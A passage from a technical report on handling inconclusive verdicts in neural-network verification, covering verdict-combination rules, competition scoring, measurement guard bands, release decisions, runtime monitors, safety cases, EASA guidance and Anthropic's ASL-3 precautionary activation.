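His example is a channel that delivers messages faithfully until it loses one, if it ever does, and then immediately sends the tester an apology. If all the messages arrive and are valid, the evidence is a pass. If the tester receives an apology, the lost message may have been valid or invalid, so the evidence is inconclusive.

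A pass in this sense covers one run. Baumgarten notes that a faulty alternative in the implementation may not occur during the tests. An organisation that imports protocol test results should therefore treat each pass as a test that found no violation, not as a proof for every input.

TTCN-3, a programming language for tests whose standard ETSI (2021) publishes, has a rule for combining verdicts within a test. The verdict starts as "none", and each new result can leave it unchanged or move it further along this order:

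**none → pass → inconclusive → fail**

If the steps of a test give pass, inconclusive and pass, the test is inconclusive. If a fourth step fails, the whole test fails, and later passes cannot change that. This is the "and" rule from the table above, which suits tests where every step must succeed.

The same rule would be wrong for repeated attempts to prove one requirement. If verifier A times out and verifier B then proves the requirement, TTCN-3's order would keep the verdict at inconclusive when it should be pass. An organisation should use the four-step rule to combine attempts at one requirement, and the "and" rule to combine requirements that must all hold.

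ETSI's *LibCommon_VerdictControl*, a library for TTCN-3, records an inconclusive verdict after a timeout, a fail after an error and a pass otherwise. Treating an error as a fail is reasonable if the error means that the system gave a wrong response. If the testing software crashed, the verdict should be inconclusive, because the system may have done nothing wrong.

### Two shortcuts on 200 requirements

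Two simpler rules avoid inconclusive verdicts. One records a fail whenever there is no certificate, and the other records a pass whenever there is no counterexample.

Suppose an organisation has 200 requirements, of which 150 are true and 50 are false. A sound verifier certifies 120 of the true ones, and a falsifier finds valid counterexamples to 40 of the false ones. That leaves 40 requirements open, 30 true and 10 false.

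| Rule | Passes | Fails | Inconclusive | Wrong passes | Wrong fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Not certified means fail** | 120 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| **Not falsified means pass** | 160 | 40 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **Three-way rule** | 120 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The three-way rule gives the fewest correct verdicts, 160, compared with 170 for the first shortcut and 190 for the second. But the second shortcut's ten errors are the violations that the falsifier missed, so further tests of the same kind may well miss them too.

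The first shortcut, recording an inconclusive result as a fail, is easier to defend, because in safety engineering the developer normally has to show that a system is safe. But an organisation can enforce that without recording a fail, by refusing to release a system whose requirements are inconclusive. If it records a fail instead, engineers will look for 30 faults that don't exist.

Baumgarten calls a verdict strategy "acceptable" if it never gives a worse verdict than the evidence supports, and "wary" if it never gives a better one. The first shortcut is wary but not acceptable, and he calls its wrong fails "false accusations". The second shortcut is acceptable but not wary, while the three-way rule is both acceptable and wary.

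Baumgarten requires a correct protocol test to use a strategy that is acceptable and turns all fail evidence into a fail verdict. He doesn't require the strategy to be wary, so the second shortcut would qualify. That standard is too weak for a safety requirement, where a wrong pass can hide a hazard.

### What competition points imply about errors

Competitions penalize wrong answers. In the neural network competition, a tool that wrongly reports either a proof or a violation loses 150 points, as many as it earns from 15 correct results.

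The software verification competition SV-COMP penalizes a wrong proof twice as heavily as a false alarm. Beyer and Strejček, in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, list 2 points for a correct proof and 1 for a correctly reported violation, with losses of 32 for a wrong proof and 16 for a false alarm. Programs that check reported violations likewise lose 32 points if they reject a real violation and 16 if they confirm a false one.

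If a correct answer earns g points and a wrong one loses c, an uncertain tool gains on average by answering when

**probability of error < g / (g + c)**

| Scheme | Correct | No answer | Wrong | Answering pays if the probability of error is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neural network competition** | +10 | 0 | −150 | 6.25% |
| **SV-COMP, proof** | +2 | 0 | −32 | 5.9% |
| **SV-COMP, violation** | +1 | 0 | −16 | 5.9% |

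SMT-COMP has no such threshold when it ranks solvers within a division. It always ranks solvers with fewer errors higher, so a solver with 1,000 correct answers and one error ranks below a solver that answers "unknown" to everything. Its overall ranking is more lenient. A solver earns up to 1 point for a division without errors and loses 2 points for a division with any error, before an adjustment for the division's size. Winterer and colleagues calculate that a solver that can answer everything should still enter a division if its probability of making an error there is below about 33%. They chose the penalty to balance reliability against the risk of discouraging new ideas.

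Scaling scores for the final ranking can also weaken the penalty for errors. In the neural network competition, the organisers scale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. In the 2026 regular track, NeuralSAT had 2,637 correct results and 94 errors, while PyRAT had 2,679 correct results and no errors. Without the scaling, NeuralSAT would have earned less than half of PyRAT's points, but its final score was 95% of PyRAT's. The errors may have been concentrated in a few benchmarks, which would have limited their effect on the total score.

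Applied to the verdicts on the 200 requirements, the unscaled points favour the three-way rule:

| Rule | Neural network competition | SV-COMP |
|---|---|---|
| **Not certified means fail** | −2,800 | −190 |
| **Not falsified means pass** | 400 | 20 |
| **Three-way rule** | 1,600 | 280 |

This result depends on the share of open requirements that are false, which here is 25%, far above the thresholds of about 6%. If an organisation had 1,000 open requirements and only 2% were false, recording them all as passes would earn 9,800 points and lose 3,000 under the neural network competition's scheme, a net gain of 6,800. This would be a good strategy in a contest, but in a safety record it would create 20 wrong passes that readers could not tell apart from the 980 correct ones.

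## What to do with an inconclusive verdict

After an inconclusive verdict, the organisation still has to decide whether to release the system. It can block the release until it has a proof, or release the system with restrictions, but the verdict stays inconclusive either way. One product's record might read "inconclusive, release blocked" and another's "inconclusive, released for ground use only".

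### Blocking a release without recording a fail

Recording every unproved requirement as a fail is simple and keeps the burden of proof on the developer, who must show that the system is safe. It also removes a reason to use weak tools. On the Tiny ImageNet benchmark described earlier, α,β-CROWN found 38 violations and NNV found one. If inconclusive verdicts had no consequences, a developer could choose NNV and report only one fail.

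The main objection to counting every unproved requirement as a fail is that it would penalise the networks for a weakness in the tool. On the same benchmark, the networks would have 63 fails with α,β-CROWN and 200 with NNV, even though α,β-CROWN proved all of the extra 137 requirements.

Recording an inconclusive result as a fail also sends engineers after a defect that may not exist, when they may only have needed a better verifier. Laboratory customers face a similar problem. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association for laboratory accreditation, explains that a customer whose instrument is reported as "Failed" has to investigate the effect on its own products, which can lead to expensive recalls. And if someone later finds a real counterexample, the recorded verdict is still "fail", so readers may not notice that the evidence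 has become much worse.

Blocking the release by default avoids these problems and leaves the burden of proof with the developer. The developer then gains nothing by using a weak tool, because an inconclusive verdict blocks a release just as a fail does. The risk is that a manager with a deadline will grant exceptions too easily, because "inconclusive" sounds less alarming than "fail". The organisation should decide beforehand who, other than the developer, may grant an exception and on what evidence.

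### The uncertainty zone in measurement

Inspectors of manufactured parts have the same problem, because a measurement close to a limit may not show whether the true value is above or below it. Suppose a shaft's diameter may be at most 20 mm. The gauge has an expanded uncertainty of 0.012 mm, so the true diameter lies within 0.012 mm of the reading about 95% of the time.

ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017), a standard better known as ISO 14253-1, by default requires a probability of at least 95% that a part conforms before an inspector can declare that it does. With a single limit, this takes a safety margin of about 0.83 times the expanded uncertainty, or 0.01 mm here. If the inspector also needs 95% to declare that a part does not conform, there are three possible results:

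| Measured diameter | What the inspector can establish |
|---|---|
| **Up to 19.99 mm** | The shaft conforms |
| **Between 19.99 and 20.01 mm** | Neither conformity nor nonconformity |
| **20.01 mm or more** | The shaft does not conform |

ISO calls the middle range the uncertainty zone and counts it against whoever has to prove conformity or nonconformity. For a supplier who has to prove conformity, the zone is part of the rejection zone, so a reading of 19.995 mm is not good enough. For a customer who has to prove nonconformity, it is part of the acceptance zone, so a reading of 20.005 mm does not justify a complaint. A developer who wants to release an AI component is in the supplier's position.

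ILAC calls the safety margin a guard band. One of the rules it describes adds two outcomes to pass and fail. A reading inside the guard band is a "conditional pass" if it is on the passing side of the limit and a "conditional fail" if it is on the failing side. For a reading very close to the limit, the chance that the true value lies on the other side can be as high as 50%.

These two conditional verdicts do not suit verification results. A gauge reading of 19.995 mm is an estimate of the shaft's diameter, so the shaft probably conforms, but a verifier's lower bound is not an estimate of the smallest margin. Networks A and B had the same negative bound, although only B violated its requirement. An assessor who recorded a "conditional pass" or "conditional fail" according to how far the bound was from zero would imply knowledge that nobody has about whether the network meets its requirement.

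ILAC's advice on timing does apply to formal verification. ILAC expects the laboratory and the customer to agree on the decision rule before anyone takes a measurement, because the same reading may pass with a narrow guard band and fail with a wider one. A developer who picks the tolerance or the accepted tools after seeing the results can influence the verdict in the same way.

Measurement standards give less guidance on the next step. ISO 10576, another standard on conformity and uncertainty, gives no rules for acting on an inconclusive result, according to the scope statement published by BSI, the British standards body. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), from UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation service, includes an example that specifies an action. In the example, a pressure must not exceed 120 kPa. If the expanded uncertainty is at most 2 kPa, a reading up to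 120 kPa is a pass and one above 130 kPa is a fail. Every other result means "Retest".

After an inconclusive verdict, engineers have to change something before they run the verifier again, because the same settings will usually produce the same bound. Repeating a measurement is different, since the second measurement has different random errors and so provides new information.

### A speeding fine and a safety limit

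ILAC mentions speeding tickets as a case where the guard band protects the accused. Police should issue a ticket only if the measured speed makes it 99.9% certain that the driver exceeded the limit. Suppose the limit is 100 km/h and the radar's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 km/h. The guard band is then 3.09 × 2, or about 6.2 km/h, so police can fine drivers only for readings above 106.2 km/h.

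Suppose a manufacturer uses the same radar to show that a speed limiter keeps a lorry at or below 100 km/h. For the same certainty, the reading must be below 93.8 km/h. A reading of 98 km/h would prove neither that a driver was speeding nor that the limiter works. The driver would not be penalised, because the police have to prove speeding, but the limiter could not be sold, because the manufacturer has to prove that it works.

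An organisation can refuse to deploy a network it has bought if it cannot prove that the network meets a requirement. The same inconclusive result is not enough to accuse the supplier of delivering a defective network, because that requires a valid counterexample or an accepted proof of violation.

### When the risk of release is worth taking

Where no law or contract requires a proof, the organisation can compare the costs of waiting and releasing. Let p be the probability that the requirement is false, D the cost of delay, and F the cost of a failure in service. If a violation would cause such a failure, and the delay would prevent it, releasing now has an expected cost of p × F and waiting costs D. The organisation should release only if

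**p < D / F**

Suppose the airline from the start of the report is considering using its network on the ground or in flight, and a delay costs €20,000 in either case. A failure costs €100,000 on the ground and €50 million in flight. As in the earlier example, a proof attempt and a search for counterexamples have both failed, and the probability of a violation is 5%.

| Use | Highest acceptable p | Expected cost of releasing | Cost of waiting | Decision |
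|---|---|---|---|---|
| **On the ground** | 20% | €5,000 | €20,000 | Release |
| **In flight** | 0.04% | €2.5 million | €20,000 | Wait |

Before the search, the probability in that example was 36%, which would have ruled out both uses. After the search, the verdict was still inconclusive, but ground use was no longer ruled out.

The airline could hardly ever show that p was below the 0.04% threshold. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence would require a record of about 7,500 comparable requirements, all of which turned out to be true. When a failure would be catastrophic, a proof or an additional safeguard is therefore still needed.

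The organisation should also add up the risks from all its open requirements. If the ground system has ten, each with an independent 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is about 40%. If each violation would cost €100,000 and a single delay would settle all ten, the expected cost of releasing is €50,000, so the airline should wait.

The formula overstates the risk of release if most violations never cause a failure. If only one in ten does, the highest acceptable p is ten times what the formula gives. The formula understates the risk if F includes only the company's own losses. The company pays for the delay, but a failure may harm passengers, so F has to include that harm too.

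### Remedies and the evidence they produce

The reason codes described earlier suggest where to start. For example, a timeout may need more computing time, while an unsupported operation needs a different tool. The table shows what each remedy can add.

| Remedy | New evidence | Requirement that can then pass |
|---|---|---|
| **More computation** | A proof from the same method | The original one |
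| **Tighter bounds** | A proof from a better method | The original one |
| **Retraining for verifiability** | Proofs about a new network | The original one, but only for the new network |
| **Smaller operating domain** | A proof for a narrower region, and evidence that the system stays inside it | One that covers only that region |
| **Runtime monitor** | A proof about the monitor and a backup | One about the complete system |
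| **Statistical tests** | An upper limit on the failure rate | One that allows a stated failure rate |

Only the first two can produce a pass on the original requirement without changing the system. However, more computation can achieve little. In the worst case, each additional neuron split doubles the work, so splitting ten more multiplies it by 1,024, while doubling the time limit allows only one more split. If the log shows that the lower bound had stopped rising, a tighter method is a better choice.

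Retraining a network can let a verifier prove much more about it, but the networks Melis and colleagues trained to be easier to verify were less accurate on ordinary images than those trained only against attacks. A retrained network is also a new system, so the organisation has to reassess every requirement, including those the old network passed.

Restricting the operating domain works only if the system can detect when it is about to leave that domain and has a safe fallback. The temperature network described earlier had a proof for 20 to 80 degrees but none below 20. The organisation could release it for that range if the surrounding software switches to a conventional controller below 20 degrees and someone has verified the switch.

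A runtime monitor checks the system while it operates and switches to a simpler backup when necessary. Suppose a neural network controls a car that never exceeds 20 m/s, and no verifier can prove that the network always brakes in time for a stationary obstacle. Full braking at 8 m/s² stops the car within 25 metres. If the monitor takes up to half a second to react, the car may travel another 10 metres before it brakes. A monitor that applies full braking when an obstacle is still 35 metres away therefore prevents a collision, whatever the network does.

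That proof takes a few lines of arithmetic, but it assumes that the brakes work, that the distance sensor detects every obstacle in time, and that the network cannot override the monitor. The car may also brake hard when the network would have stopped it more gently.

Statistical tests are useful when the organisation can accept a limit on the failure rate instead of a guarantee. The organisation should check that this weaker claim is enough for the intended use before paying for the tests.

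### Recording the gap in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can include a requirement with an inconclusive verdict as long as the main conclusion does not depend on that requirement.

In the braking example, the main claim is that the car stops before it reaches an obstacle. If the safety case relied on the network alone, this claim would be inconclusive too. With the monitor, the car stops in time if either the network or the backup brakes early enough. The requirement on the backup passes, so the main claim also passes under the "or" rule from the previous section.

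The entry for the open requirement could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Requirement** | The network brakes in time for every stationary obstacle |
| **Verdict** | Inconclusive (timeout) |
| **Evidence** | A proof for speeds up to 12 m/s, and 200,000 simulated runs up to 20 m/s without a collision |
| **Gap** | The network may brake too late between 12 and 20 m/s |
| **Safeguard** | The monitor applies full braking at 35 metres |
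| **Assumption** | The distance sensor is independent of the network's camera |
| **Release decision** | The safety board approves use up to 20 m/s with the monitor active |
| **Review** | After a software change, a counterexample or an intervention by the monitor, and within six months in any case |

The "gap" entry matters because a reader who sees only "200,000 runs without a collision" could mistake it for a pass. The review entry lets engineers update the record as the system is used. Each time the monitor intervenes, they can replay the situation in a simulator with the monitor turned off. If the network brakes too late, the replay is a candidate counterexample, and the verdict on the network becomes a fail once the usual checks confirm it. The main claim still passes because the proof about the backup does not rely on the network.

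### What EASA asks of applicants without a proof

DO-333 sets conditions for developers who use formal proofs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also considers applicants who have no such proofs. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, sets out what EASA expects to require but is not yet binding.

One objective is for the applicant to verify the model's robustness in adverse conditions. EASA expects the applicant to use test cases, including rare situations, inputs from outside the intended domain and adversarial inputs. It calls formal methods promising but, for now, limited to "local evaluations", such as proofs about small regions around individual images. An applicant can therefore address the objective without a proof for the whole operating domain. EASA is more demanding about converting the trained model into the deployed one,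 which it expects to require specific verification methods, such as formal ones.

If an applicant cannot fully meet the objectives on how the model learned and how well people can explain it, EASA wants them to determine whether the remaining risk needs an extra layer of protection. Its main example is a monitor that checks the model's output and switches to a traditional backup system. The need for such protection grows with the AI's authority and the importance of its function. Applicants cannot use this protection to make up for gaps in the safety assessment.

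EASA will initially refuse applications with machine learning in components at the highest assurance levels, which cover the most critical functions and are levels A and B for airborne equipment. It cites limited experience and the lack of accepted ways to meet some of the objectives at those levels. The developer therefore has the burden of proof, and EASA can refuse approval without claiming that a particular network is defective.

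Binding rules are still some way off. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, and the comment period ended on 10 March 2026, according to EASA's consultation list. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had still not responded to the comments in September 2026. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

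According to EASA, as quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal keeps an initial limit on how critical an AI system's function may be and prohibits safety-related systems from learning during operation. Organisations would also have to define measurable performance indicators and monitor the system in service. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. EASA's concept paper is more permissive. It anticipates that it will not always be possible to open the black box fully, and offers safeguards as a partial remedy.

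EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of the concept paper, which was open for comment until 12 August. It would extend the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that may operate without a person present. In those systems, the backup cannot depend on a pilot to notice the problem and take over.

### A capability that Anthropic could not rule out

AI companies face a similar decision when they test a language model for dangerous abilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy required stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

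In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic explained that it had not determined whether the model had crossed this threshold, but could no longer clearly rule that out, as it had for every earlier model. It therefore released the model with the stricter protections, including filters against help with such weapons and stronger security against theft of the model.

In this report's terms, the requirement was that the model lack the dangerous capability, and the verdict was inconclusive. Anthropic put the burden of proof on the claim that the model was safe, but it did not record the capability as demonstrated. It also kept the filters narrow, which limited the disruption to ordinary users if the model turned out to lack the capability.

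The verdict on the model stays the same with the filters in place. The filters count toward a separate requirement, that the model and filters together do not give dangerous help. If that requirement covers every possible prompt, tests alone leave its verdict inconclusive too.
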